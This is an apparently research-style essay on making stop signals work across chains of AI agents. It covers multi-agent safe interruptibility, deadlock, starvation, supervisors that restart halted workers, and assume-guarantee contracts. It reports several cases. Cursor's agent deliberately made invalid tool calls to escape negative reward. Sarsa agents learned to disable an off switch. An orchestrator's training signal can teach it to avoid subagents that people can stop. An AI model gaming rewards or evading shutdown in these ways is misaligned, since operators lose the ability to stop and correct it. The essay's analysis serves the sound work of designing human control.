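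Suppose *b* currently prefers b₁, and *a* plays a₀. Agent *a* gets its reward only if *b* plays b₀. For that to happen, *b* must not give way (probability 1 − θ), must explore (ε) and must happen to pick b₀ (1/2). So the probability of a reward is

(ε/2)(1 − θ).

With ε = 0.2, this is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. What *a* learns about a₀ therefore depends on how often *b* gives way, so the second condition fails, even though Q-learning is neutral and each agent would have been safe alone.

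The damage can also outlast the interruptions. With θ still at 0.9, *b* plays b₁ at least 90% of the time whatever it prefers, so *a* comes to prefer a₁. Likewise, *a* plays a₀ at least 90% of the time, so *b* comes to prefer b₀. If the interruptions then stop, both agents play their preferred actions, a₁ and b₀, and earn nothing. They would not have settled there without interruptions, because either could have gained by switching.

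### Dropping the interrupted steps

To repair this, El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that after each step, before any learning, every agent receives a signal showing whether an interruption of any agent took effect. The agents then discard all steps in which one did. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that with this change, independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration regain dynamic safe interruptibility. In the matching game, only the steps in which both agents acted freely remain, so the chance that a₀ is rewarded no longer depends on θ. In the invented car example, Bob's car would go back to comparing 10 with 9 and keep its distance.

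One drawback is lost data. If the operator tries to interrupt all *m* agents at every step, only a fraction (1 − θ)ᵐ of the steps remains, which is 1% for two agents at θ = 0.9. The loss is tolerable when interruptions are rarer. Fifty agents, each independently interrupted in 1% of steps, would keep about 60% of their data.

Discarding the wrong data can introduce a new bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which one action is worth γ/3 and another γ/2. The first action sometimes leads to a state where an interruption always occurs, and the trainer then deletes the whole episode. Only the first action's good outcomes remain in the data, so it appears to be worth 2γ/3. The agent then prefers the first action, and operators have to interrupt more often than before.

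The repair avoids this because it removes single steps, and whether an interruption takes effect in a step doesn't depend on how that step turns out. If an agent makes a mistake and the operator then intervenes, the mistake stays in the data and the repair removes only the forced action. An engineer who deletes the entire run loses that protection.

The first interface condition for a chain of learning agents is therefore that **each agent must be able to tell when another agent has been interrupted.** In the invoice system, a stop for W alone would have to be reported to R and O if they were still learning, and perhaps to a supplier's agent that W deals with. One referee who reviewed *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that published it, pointed out that cars of different brands may not exchange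 such information unless a general standard requires it. Another called the pruning "overly strong" and asked what would change if agents could share their models of the interruptions. The condition isn't sufficient, since the theorem also requires a neutral learning rule, which is internal to the agents.

### Tables, memory and halting

The proofs cover agents that can fully observe a finite set of states and store a separate value for each one. A neural network does not store separate values, so what it learns in one state changes its behaviour in others. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into. They suggest replaying experience from long uninterrupted stretches more often, but did not test this. One of the NIPS referees regretted the lack of any experiments.

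An agent that can't observe everything has to rely on memory, which an interruption can also disturb. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone whose navigation policy keeps a running memory of the traffic around it. During an override, the memory continues to update from manoeuvres the policy didn't choose, and the drone is more likely to collide after the policy regains control. Giving the policy information about the interruption reduced these collisions by 74% in the best design, without harming uninterrupted flights. The study simulated only one drone, but it suggests that information about an interruption can affect an agent's behaviour even within one flight, before any retraining.

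Both definitions concern what agents learn, and neither requires anything to halt, which is a bigger limitation for the question of shutdown. Newer policy documents use "interruptibility" differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, without the agent being able to tamper with that ability. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that stopping a distributed system requires tracking every sub-process its agents have delegated. A group of agents could have dynamic safe interruptibility and still fail both requirements.

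The training procedure requires agents to disregard some stop signals, because θ has to start below 1. With the schedule 1 − c/log *t* and *c* = 1, an agent obeys 90% of stop signals after about 22,000 steps, but reaches 99% only after about 10⁴³. El Mhamdi and colleagues chose such slow schedules to handle an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect much faster ones to be enough in practice. But an agent in the middle of this training would not count as shutdownable.

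### Does this apply to language models?

Later work has mostly extended the theory for single agents. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers any situation where the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. It shows that the quantity a learning method optimises determines how it responds to interruptions. In a small grid world with an off switch, Q-learning and a corrected form of Sarsa learned to leave the switch alone. Standard Sarsa learned to disable it, as did an evolution strategy, which searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward in practice.

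*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) applies the same framework to groups of language models, but its "interruptions" are suggestions from a partner. The aim is for an agent to ignore bad suggestions, which is close to the opposite of how it should respond to a stop signal.

Developers often train language-model agents with policy gradients, which make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradients alongside Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. The proved guarantees therefore don't apply to these agents, but the mechanism behind the two-car example plausibly does.

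Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, train a main agent and its subagents together on research questions. For each question, the system makes several attempts and scores each final answer. The main agent's training signal for an attempt is

(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose operators interrupt some subagents during such training. In four attempts, the main agent delegates to a closely supervised subagent twice and does the work itself twice. Three attempts succeed, and the fourth fails because an operator stopped the subagent. The average score is 0.75, so each success gets a signal of +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. The signals total −1.15 for the two attempts with delegation and +1.15 for the two without. Training would therefore push the main agent to delegate less to the subagent that people can stop, even though nobody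 interrupted the main agent. Wu and colleagues use a separate judge to avoid penalizing subagents whose reports were helpful, but the main agent always receives the full team signal.

Only one agent needs to learn for this to happen, provided it can choose which agents it works with, just as only Bob's car had to change. Wu and colleagues report that the model Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate while its subagents stayed fixed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Puppeteer, which trains a central orchestrator to choose which agent acts next.

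Discarding the interrupted attempts would remove the bias in this example, since the other three scores are equal and give no signal, but it could create an incentive to get interrupted. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor retrains its agent on users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures. If training discarded interrupted runs, an agent that could provoke an interruption might likewise learn to do so when it was likely to fail. Counting those runs as failures would bring back the incentive to avoid interruptions.

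The result is therefore relevant to language-model agents that train together, if interruptions occur during their training, and to deployed agents whose use provides data for later training. If O, R and W have fixed weights and carry nothing from one run to the next, R can't learn from W being stopped in one run to prevent it in a later one. Notes or shared memory that persist between runs could make such learning possible without changing the weights, since an orchestrator might record that jobs given to W tend to get cut off.

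## The view that coordination can block a stop: deadlock, starvation and automatic restart

Agents with fixed weights and no memory between runs can form a system that does not stop, even if none of them resists the stop. The agents may wait for one another in a circle, the stop signal may stay queued behind other messages forever, or a supervising program may replace an agent that has halted. These failures come from how the agents pass messages and work to one another, so each suggests a condition on the interface between them.

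### O waits for W, and W waits for O

Suppose that O reads its control channel, where stop signals arrive, only after W has replied about the current invoice. W, for its part, replies only after O has confirmed the amount. A run can then go like this:

1. O sends W an invoice and waits for the reply.
2. W asks O to confirm the amount and waits for the confirmation.
3. The operator sends O a stop signal, which stays unread in the control channel.

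Nothing more happens between O and W. O would have obeyed the signal if it had checked its control channel. It passed the company's test because a stand-in for W replied at once, so O soon checked the channel.

While the standstill lasts, no new payment order is placed, but O doesn't halt either, and if O was supposed to pass the stop signal on to R, R keeps running. An accountant may also notice the stuck invoice and confirm the amount to W by hand. W then places the order and replies, and O reads the stop signal only after that.

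This is a *deadlock*, a state in which components wait for one another and none can proceed. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, gave the four conditions that textbooks still use. They had in mind programs competing for tape drives and files, but O and W compete in the same way for each other's attention:

1. **Mutual exclusion.** Each task claims exclusive control of what it needs. O and W each attend to one exchange at a time.
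2. **Wait for.** A task keeps what it has while it waits for more. O stays with the invoice while it waits for W, and W does likewise.
3. **No preemption.** Nobody can take a resource from a task by force. The stop signal cannot pull O away from its wait.
4. **Circular wait.** Each task in a circle holds something that the next one wants.

A deadlock requires all four conditions, so designers can prevent it by removing any one of them. Coffman and colleagues list a remedy for each of the last three. A task can request everything it needs at once, which here means O sends the confirmed amount along with the invoice. A task that is refused a resource can release the ones it holds. All tasks can also request resources in the same fixed order, so no circle of waiting tasks can form.

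The third condition matters most for shutdown because a stop that can interrupt O's wait is a form of preemption, so deadlock can block a stop only if it cannot interrupt that wait.

### Testing the parts is not enough

It is easy to show that two deadlock-free processes can deadlock together. In CSP, a mathematical language for communicating processes, one can write the relevant part of O and W as

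O = reply → confirm → O
W = confirm → reply → W

where the arrow means "and then". An event that both processes share happens only if both take part. With a cooperative partner, either process could run forever. Together, O will accept only "reply" and W will accept only "confirm", so neither event can happen. If O accepts a stop only after "reply", the stop can't happen either.

The company might respond by testing larger groups of agents, but these tests can also miss a deadlock. Brookes and Roscoe (1989), in *Deadlock analysis in networks of communicating processes*, describe a chain in which the process at the left end sends message *b* to the right after it receives *a*, and the process at the right end sends *a* to the left after it receives *b*. The processes between them pass messages along. Neither end can send first, so the chain deadlocks at once. If any process is removed, the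 rest are deadlock-free, because the surroundings can now supply a message where that process was. In a chain of ten such agents, every test of nine or fewer would therefore pass.

This chain has no loop in it, so a simple shape is not enough to prevent deadlock. Brookes and Roscoe do prove that networks shaped like a tree are deadlock-free, but only under these conditions:

- The set of processes stays fixed, and so do the events each can take part in.
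- No more than two processes share any event.
- Each process is deadlock-free on its own and can't get lost in endless internal activity.
- Either each process is ready to communicate with at most one other at any moment and every pair is deadlock-free, or no pair can get into a *strong conflict*. In a strong conflict, two processes each want to communicate with the other but can't agree on an event, neither can do anything outside the network, and at least one has nobody else to turn to.

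The proof supposes a deadlock, in which every process is waiting for another. Starting from any process, one can move to the process it is waiting for and repeat. Because the network is finite, this path must eventually return to a process it has already visited, forming a cycle. The last condition rules out a cycle of two, and a tree contains no larger cycle, so the deadlock is impossible. The theorem allows one pair with a strong conflict if that pair is deadlock-free, but the chain above has two such pairs, one at each end.

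This result helps designers because they need to check only single agents and pairs. But agent chains often don't meet its conditions. R sends its findings directly to W, so O, R and W form a triangle. An orchestrator that creates subagents during a run changes the set of processes. A broadcast stop that requires all agents to take part at once would be an event shared by more than two.

The third condition causes a more basic difficulty, because in CSP neither a halted process nor a deadlocked one can perform any event. To distinguish the two, a model of shutdown has to give halted agents something to do, such as answering "halted" to anyone who asks. A stop can also create a deadlock among the agents it doesn't reach. If O halts while W is waiting for a confirmation, W will wait forever unless it receives its own stop.

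*The Pursuit of Deadlock Freedom* (Roscoe and Dathi, 1986) gives methods that also use local checks but do not require a tree. It compares them to the standard proof that a loop terminates, in which some quantity falls with each pass. To rule out deadlock, it is enough to give each agent a number and show that an agent only ever waits for one with a lower number. If O has 3, R has 2 and W has 1, O may wait for R and W, and R may wait for W. Although the three form a triangle, they cannot deadlock, because the numbers can't keep falling around a circle.

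*A Design Strategy for Deadlock-Free Concurrent Systems* (Martin and Welch, 1997) gives client-server rules that programmers can use to get such an ordering. On each link, one process is the client and the other is the server. Requests and replies alternate, and a client that has sent a request must be ready for the reply. A server that is ready for requests must be ready for them on all its links. If every process follows the rules and the client-server links form no cycle, the network is deadlock-free.

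O and W break the last rule because O is W's client for the invoice and W is O's client for the confirmation. W can fix this by ending the exchange with the reply "the amount needs confirmation", after which O sends a new request with the answer. They exchange the same information, but W no longer waits for O in the middle of a job. Developers can therefore avoid circular waits through the design of the agents' interfaces, without knowing anything about the models inside. Some programming languages can enforce similar rules through types, which a compiler checks before the program runs.

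### Accepting a stop in every state

A better-designed O could still receive a stop while it waits for W. *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata* (Lynch and Tuttle, 1988) gives a model in which every component can always receive inputs. An automaton's actions are inputs, outputs or internal steps. It controls when its outputs and internal steps occur, but its surroundings control when inputs occur. The paper calls the automaton *input-enabled*, meaning that for every state *s* and every input action π, it must have a transition (*s*, π, *s′*) to some next state *s′*. In CSP, by contrast, a process can block an input by not taking part in it.

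Input-enabledness composes, unlike deadlock-freedom. If each component accepts all its inputs in every state, so does the whole system. This makes input-enabledness a natural first requirement for a stop signal, and it applies to O, R and W whichever of them is waiting. They may still deadlock over an invoice, but the operator can halt them all if the stop signal can reach each of them directly.

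But a system can accept an input without acting on it. One of Lynch and Tuttle's examples is a candy machine that accepts every push of its buttons and never dispenses anything. Similarly, an agent's inbox could accept a stop signal at any time, while the agent keeps working until it happens to check the inbox.

The condition must therefore require an agent to accept a stop in every state, including while it waits for a model, a tool or another agent, and then move to a state in which it can start no further work. O fails this in the deadlock example even if its control channel never rejects a message.

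### A stop that never gets its turn

Suppose now that W receives findings and stop signals in one inbox and reads findings first. If R always has another finding ready, W never reads the stop signals.

1. R sends W several findings.
2. The operator sends W a stop signal.
3. W reads a finding and places a payment order.
4. R sends W another finding.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat.

This is *starvation*. The agents are not waiting on each other in a circle, and the system keeps getting work done, so a proof that it cannot deadlock does not rule this out. It is worse than the deadlock because payments continue after the stop signal is sent. If a signal counts as received only when W reads it, W still meets the requirement to halt on receipt. The company's test would miss the problem because W's inbox contained only the stop signal during the test.

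Theorists usually exclude such runs by assuming *fairness*. Lynch and Tuttle illustrate it with a greedy customer who presses a button again and again without giving the candy machine a chance to respond. They group the actions that a system controls into classes, normally one for each component. An infinite run is fair if, for each class, at least one of these holds:

- Actions from the class occur infinitely often.
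- The run passes infinitely often through states in which no action from the class is possible.

The run in which the customer presses forever is unfair, because the machine could dispense a bar at any time after the first press but never does.

This assumption does not by itself guarantee that W ever reads a stop signal. If "read a finding" and "read a stop" belong to the same class, W can satisfy the assumption by reading findings forever. Putting "read a stop" in its own class helps only if W can read the stop at any moment. If W can read it only between jobs, the run contains infinitely many moments when W cannot read it, so the second clause is satisfied even if W never does. Even when W can read the stop at any moment, fairness guarantees only that it does so eventually, so a run in which W places a thousand orders first can still be fair.

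Priority is a better remedy. Baeten, Bergstra and Klop, in *Syntax and Defining Equations for an Interrupt Mechanism in Process Algebra*, introduce an operator, θ, that removes the lower-priority options from a choice. If *a* has priority over *b* and *c*, then

θ(*a* + *b*) = *a*, but θ(*b* + *c*) = *b* + *c*,

where "+" stands for a choice. With *a* as "read a stop" and *b* as "read a finding", W always reads the stop if both are available. Cleaveland and Hennessy (1990), in *Priorities in process algebras*, build priority into the rules for how actions execute. They define when two processes with priorities count as equivalent, and prove that the equivalence is a congruence. This means that an engineer can replace a component with an equivalent one without changing how the larger system behaves, so adding priorities doesn't rule out reasoning about a system piece by piece.

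The first of priority's two limits is distance. In *A Process Algebra with Distributed Priorities* (Cleaveland, Lüttgen and Natarajan, 1996), an action can take precedence only over others at the same location, which is realistic for agents on separate machines. A stop waiting at O does not hold back a payment at W, so each agent needs its own stop signal and priority rule.

Priority also takes effect only when an agent makes a choice. If W checks for messages between jobs and a job can take ten minutes, even a top-priority stop may wait ten minutes, so the interface should also limit the time between checks. Martin and Welch include a simulation of a bungee rope in which each section checks for new settings at the start of each cycle and carries on if there are none. An agent could check for a stop in the same way before every model request and tool call. The limit has to include time spent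 waiting for other agents, because a section of rope that waited forever for its neighbour would never begin the next cycle.

### A supervisor that replaces the halted worker

Suppose W meets all these conditions and halts promptly. The company wants every invoice paid eventually, so it also runs a supervisor, a small program that restarts crashed workers.

1. W accepts an invoice.
2. The operator sends W a stop signal, and W halts.
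3. The supervisor notices that W has gone silent, concludes that it has crashed and starts a replacement, W′, with the same invoice.
4. W′ places the payment order.

W obeyed the signal, but W′ never received one. The supervisor worked as designed when it replaced W, because a halted worker stops responding just as a crashed one does. W′ may even be an exact copy of W, and just as willing to stop.

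The problem arises because two of the company's requirements conflict. "Every accepted invoice is eventually paid" is a liveness property, and "no payment goes out after the stop" is a safety property. If the stop comes after W accepts the invoice but before payment, no system can satisfy both. The company has to weaken the first to "every accepted invoice is eventually paid *unless someone stops the task*", and the supervisor then needs a way to know whether anyone has stopped it.

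The interface must therefore distinguish a deliberate halt from a crash. Relying on a final message from W is unreliable, because W can't send one if the operator cuts its power. It is safer for the operator's software to record the stop before it sends the signal, and for the supervisor to check the record before it restarts anything. The record should name the task as well as the worker, because W′ is a new worker and a stop recorded only for W wouldn't apply to it.

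A supervisor can be an ordinary loop that calls an agent again after every error. If a stop reaches the loop as just another error, the loop will undo it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 17 retry loops without an effective limit in published agent software. In one, a planner asks a language model for a plan and, if it can't read the answer, ignores the error and asks again until it can. The paper also points out that a limit on an inner agent's turns doesn't limit an outer loop that keeps calling that agent. Likewise, halting W does not halt whatever keeps starting it. The study did not send stop signals, so it shows that such loops exist but not how often one defeats a stop.

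### Deadlocks and endless loops among language-model agents

Deadlock theory assumes processes that follow fixed rules, but a language model might notice that it is stuck and find a way out. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, to test how well models avoid deadlock. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat.

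In the experiment, copies of one model played all the philosophers for up to 30 steps. At each step, a philosopher saw only its own forks and could grab the left one, grab the right one, release or wait. With five philosophers acting at the same time and no messages between them, the share of episodes with a deadlock was:

| Model | Episodes | Deadlocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% |
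| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% |

Every model had a higher rate than agents moving at random, though the difference for GPT-5.2 could be chance. This is probably because identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same move, unlike random ones. An orchestrator that runs several copies of one model has the same symmetry.

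The deadlock rate depended heavily on the rules of the exchange. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 90% to 0% (0 of 20 episodes) when the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. Three rounds of discussion before each move also brought the rate to 0%, but required four to five times as many model calls. A single round left it at 86.7%. With ten philosophers instead of five, the rate was 10%. A result of 0 in 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

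When the philosophers took turns, four of the six kinds of player never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 still did in 60% of episodes. It chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, and the philosophers held one fork each until time ran out.

These rates probably overstate how often agents would be permanently stuck. *DPBench* records a deadlock as soon as all forks are taken and nobody has two, although any philosopher could release a fork at the next step. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the experiment supports the theorists' main practical claim that a simple rule about which resource each agent takes first can matter more than which model the agents use.

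Agents can avoid deadlock without doing anything useful. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's 630-episode follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), found that Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 with five philosophers even though none of them ate. The scoring gave a bonus for avoiding deadlock whether or not anyone ate. Similarly, a company that tested its agents only for deadlock could fail to notice that they never handle a stop.

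Endless loops are easier to look for in real software. Hou and colleagues built a tool that searches an agent project's code for cycles that can keep calling models, tools or other agents without an effective limit. It flagged 74 cases in 6,549 public projects, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In 14 of the confirmed cases, several agents could keep talking to one another without a turn limit. Another confirmed case was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA that asks the model again whenever its answer is empty.

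That is only 0.7% of the projects, but the tool may have missed others, and many loops do have a limit but a very high one. Such a loop doesn't have to block a stop, since the operator can end it at any time if the agent checks for a stop on every pass. But an agent that checks only when the task is finished, as O did, may never get out of the loop to check.

Practitioners surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reported similar problems, including circular task dependencies, excessive polling and agents that carried on after reaching their goal. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) adds that looping agents have no built-in failure signal, so the fault tends to appear as a timeout or an unexplained deadlock.

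### Can a timeout solve this?

Timeouts are an old solution to this kind of deadlock. If O waits at most a minute for W's reply and then checks its control channel, the deadlock can't delay the stop by more than a minute. A timeout limits only the time between checks, but it is simple and works even if nobody has noticed the circular wait in the design.

It is hard to choose the length of the timeout. Suppose W handles 500 invoices a day and takes more than a minute over 1% of them. A one-minute timeout would give O five false alarms a day, and if O responds by sending the invoice again, W may pay it twice. A ten-minute timeout might avoid nearly all the false alarms, but it could delay a stop by ten minutes. In a deeper chain, each agent must wait long enough for the agents below it to time out first, so the longest waits are at the top, where the operator's signal usually arrives.

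What an agent does when its timeout expires also matters. If W treats a missing confirmation as permission, the timeout turns a harmless standstill into a payment. If W abandons the invoice, it may lose work. Coffman and colleagues warn that taking a resource from a task midway can lose the progress already made, and that in some cases the loss is effectively infinite. If O and W both give up and start again in the same order, they may repeat the deadlock every minute, although O can at least read a stop between attempts.

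Coffman and colleagues also describe a more precise alternative. A monitor keeps a graph of which task is waiting for which resource. If the graph contains a circle, the monitor aborts tasks until the circle is gone, where possible choosing those whose loss is least disruptive. This avoids false alarms about agents that are merely slow, but the graph has to cover every wait in the system, including those on a supplier's agent.

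O can stop without a timeout if it can wait for a reply and a stop signal at the same time and respond to whichever comes first. Timeouts don't fix starvation, because W is never idle long enough to trigger one. They can also make the restart problem worse, because a supervisor often treats a timeout as a sign that a worker has crashed. A supervisor with a one-minute timeout and no record of stops will replace a halted W after one minute.

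## The view that it holds under contracts: assume-guarantee reasoning about a stop signal

Deadlock, starvation and unwanted restarts all arise because a component depends on something that nothing guarantees, such as a reply, a turn, or a record that a halt was deliberate. The third view is that developers should make such guarantees explicit. An *assume-guarantee contract* specifies how a component will behave as long as its surroundings meet stated conditions. If every agent keeps its contract and the contracts are compatible, the chain stops when signalled, regardless of how the agents work internally.

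The method dates from the early 1980s. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) specifies each process in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions, much as programmers specify a procedure by what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) credits the assumption/guarantee form to a 1983 work by the computer scientist Cliff Jones.

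The practical appeal of assume-guarantee reasoning is that engineers can check one component at a time. Three agents with 1,000 possible states each have up to a billion joint states, but only 3,000 individual states in total.

### The composition rule

Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, give the rule in a general form. Let Eᵢ be what agent Aᵢ assumes about its surroundings and Mᵢ what it guarantees, and let E and M be the same for the whole system. The rule has three premises:

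1. M₁, …, Mₙ together imply M.
2. E and M₁, …, Mₙ together imply every Eᵢ.
3. Each Aᵢ guarantees Mᵢ under the assumption Eᵢ.

The conclusion is that A₁ ∥ … ∥ Aₙ guarantees M under the assumption E. For two agents, with E ▷ M standing for the contract "M as long as E", the rule is:

If E ∧ M₁ ∧ M₂ ⇒ E₁ ∧ E₂, then (E₁ ▷ M₁) ∧ (E₂ ▷ M₂) ⇒ (E ▷ M₁ ∧ M₂).

In words, if the agents' guarantees supply each other's assumptions, all the guarantees hold.

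The invoice system fails the second premise. W halts if it receives a stop signal, but no agent is required to send it one. The property that each agent satisfies in that system even prevents an agent from passing on a stop signal, because after receiving one it may only halt. A useful contract must require O to pass the signal on as well as halt.

An assumption doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a system that works properly if the user presses one key at a time. The system can't prevent the user from pressing two at once, and it still meets its specification if it misbehaves after that happens.

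### A deadline for a chain of three

Suppose some agents form a line and the operator signals the first. Each agent has this contract:

- **Assumption.** A stop signal takes at most *l* seconds to travel from one agent to the next.
- **Guarantee.** If a stop signal reaches the agent at time *t*, the agent forwards it by *t* + *f* and halts by *t* + *h*, but not before forwarding it.

The last agent has nobody to forward the signal to, so it only has to halt. If the operator's signal reaches the first agent at time *t*, then agent *k* halts by

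t + (k − 1)(f + l) + h.

The proof goes along the line. Let tₖ be the latest time at which the signal can reach agent *k*.

1. t₁ = t, because the operator's signal reaches the first agent at that time.
2. Agent *k* forwards the signal by tₖ + f. This step uses agent *k*'s guarantee to forward.
3. The signal reaches agent *k* + 1 by tₖ + f + l. This step uses the assumption about the link.
4. Each link therefore adds at most f + l, so tₖ = t + (k − 1)(f + l).
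5. Agent *k* halts by tₖ + h. This step uses agent *k*'s guarantee to halt.

With *f* = 1, *l* = 2 and *h* = 5 seconds, the latest times are:

| Agent | Signal arrives | Agent forwards it | Agent halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 6 | – | 11 |

If the first agent halts after half a second without forwarding the signal, it stops sooner than the contract requires, but step 2 fails and the other two agents never receive the signal. This agent would have passed the company's test. A crash before forwarding has the same effect, so operators who can't rule out crashes should send the signal by more than one route.

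Separating forwarding from halting also helps. If each agent forwarded the signal only after its five seconds of tidying up, *f* would be 5 and the three agents would halt by 5, 12 and 19 seconds. In a line of 50, the last agent would halt by 348 seconds instead of 152.

The same formula works for a tree if *k* is the agent's level and the system's contract sets a maximum depth. The formula also requires that an agent start no subagents once a stop has reached it, since a new subagent could miss the signal. A signal must count as reaching an agent when it arrives in the agent's inbox, not when the agent reads it.

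The derivation bounds how long the agents run, but it doesn't guarantee "no effect after the stop". If the payment queue is third in the chain, it can keep sending payments for 11 seconds after the stop. The bound also depends on the network. If one message takes four seconds instead of two, the third agent may run for 13 seconds even though every agent has kept its contract.

### Contracts that depend on each other

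In a line, each agent relies only on those before it. Agents that exchange work rely on each other, so their contracts can be circular. Suppose R and W promise the following:

- R sends W no new work after the stop, as long as W has sent R none.
- W sends R no new work after the stop, as long as R has sent W none.

Each agent promises to send no new work as long as the other sends none. It follows that neither sends new work, although the reasoning looks circular. One of them would have to break its promise first, and at that moment the other would still have kept its own, so the first agent's assumption would hold and it would be violating its contract. The argument works because these promises are safety properties, which an agent violates at a definite moment.

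A plain "if E, then M" is too weak for this. R could send new work first and still satisfy its contract if W sent some later. *Conjoining Specifications* therefore requires the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. This also rules out both agents breaking their promises in the same step. If both have kept their promises up to step *n*, both assumptions have held up to step *n*, so both guarantees must hold up to step *n* + 1.

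The argument fails for liveness. Suppose O and W each promise, "I stop if you eventually stop." If neither ever stops, both have kept their contracts, because neither assumption came true.

Abadi and Lamport illustrate the difference with two small programs. One repeatedly copies the variable *d* into *c*, the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*, and both variables start at 0. Each program keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other stays at 0, and together they keep both at 0. Each program also makes its own variable eventually equal 1 if the other eventually equals 1, but together they never produce a 1. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission", which happen at no particular instant, so neither program is the first to fail.

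Designers can often avoid the problem by keeping liveness out of the assumptions. The main theorem of *Composing Specifications* requires the assumptions to be safety properties, but the guarantees may include liveness. For example, R and W could each promise to send no new work after the stop and to halt eventually, as long as the other sends no new work. The theorem allows this circular dependence because neither agent assumes that the other will eventually halt.

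### Induction over time, and what a deadline adds

Some systems do need mutual promises about liveness. In *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982) proved safety by induction on the number of messages sent, and liveness with techniques similar to those for proving that a program terminates.

In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, McMillan (1999) extends circular reasoning to liveness by induction over time. To prove O's property at time *t*, one may assume W's property only up to time *t* − 1. More generally, whenever proofs of properties depend on each other in a cycle, at least one dependency in that cycle must include such a delay.

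McMillan's example is a processor that runs instructions out of order. Sometimes an instruction in one unit waits for a result from another unit, and sometimes the reverse. This circular dependence is harmless because an instruction that produces a value always enters the processor at least one time step before the instruction that uses it. This reduced the proof to five automatic checks, which covered any number of registers and execution units and took 3.2 seconds on a 1990s PC. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, used a theorem prover to verify that one of McMillan's assume-guarantee rules is sound.

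The method rightly gives no proof when each agent's contract is "I stop if you eventually stop". At the first moment, there is no earlier time to make assumptions about, so at least one agent would have to stop regardless of what the other does, which neither contract requires.

The chain contract has no such gap, because an agent has duties under it only after a signal has arrived. For the same reason, the contract also works in a loop. Suppose O forwards the stop to R, R to W, and W back to O. With the same numbers, the signal returns to O within nine seconds. If O has already halted, the repeated signal has no effect, and otherwise O can ignore it. In a network with loops, *k* is an agent's position on the shortest route from the operator.

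A deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that both agents stop. *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time* (Abadi and Lamport, 1992) shows this with two components that each promise to send a 0 by noon if the other does. The stopping version is "I stop by noon if you stop by noon." If neither agent stops, both miss the deadline at the same instant, so neither has failed first. The promises therefore guarantee only that either both stop by noon or neither does. If W instead promises to stop by noon whatever O does, and O keeps its conditional promise, both must stop.

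This matters for orderly shutdowns, in which an agent halts only after others report that they have halted. If O waits for W's report and W waits for O's, they are back in a circular wait. A better promise for O is "I halt when W reports, or after five seconds, whichever comes first". Then O's deadline no longer depends on W.

### A limit on circular rules

A circular rule needs a side condition to exclude arguments like "I stop if you eventually stop". Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, proves that such a condition has a price. The result uses three terms:

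- A rule is *sound* if it never leads to a false conclusion.
- It is *complete* if its side condition holds whenever its premises and conclusion are true.
- It is *compositional* if nobody has to examine both systems together to apply it. The side condition may combine only a fixed number of yes-or-no facts, each about one system.

No circular rule can have all three properties, except in very simple settings.

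The invoice system illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose one fault makes R go on sending findings about one supplier after the stop, and another lets W go on paying one supplier. A payment goes out only if the two suppliers are the same. With nine suppliers, there are nine faulty versions of R and nine of W, and a pair is safe exactly when the suppliers differ.

Suppose the side condition uses three yes-or-no facts about R. These allow only eight combinations of answers, so with more than eight suppliers, two versions of R must give the same answers, say those for suppliers 4 and 7. A complete rule has to accept R's version 4 with W's version 7, because that pair is safe. But then it also accepts R's version 7 with W's version 7, which pays supplier 7 after the stop, so the rule is unsound. Using more facts only raises the number of suppliers needed for this to happen.

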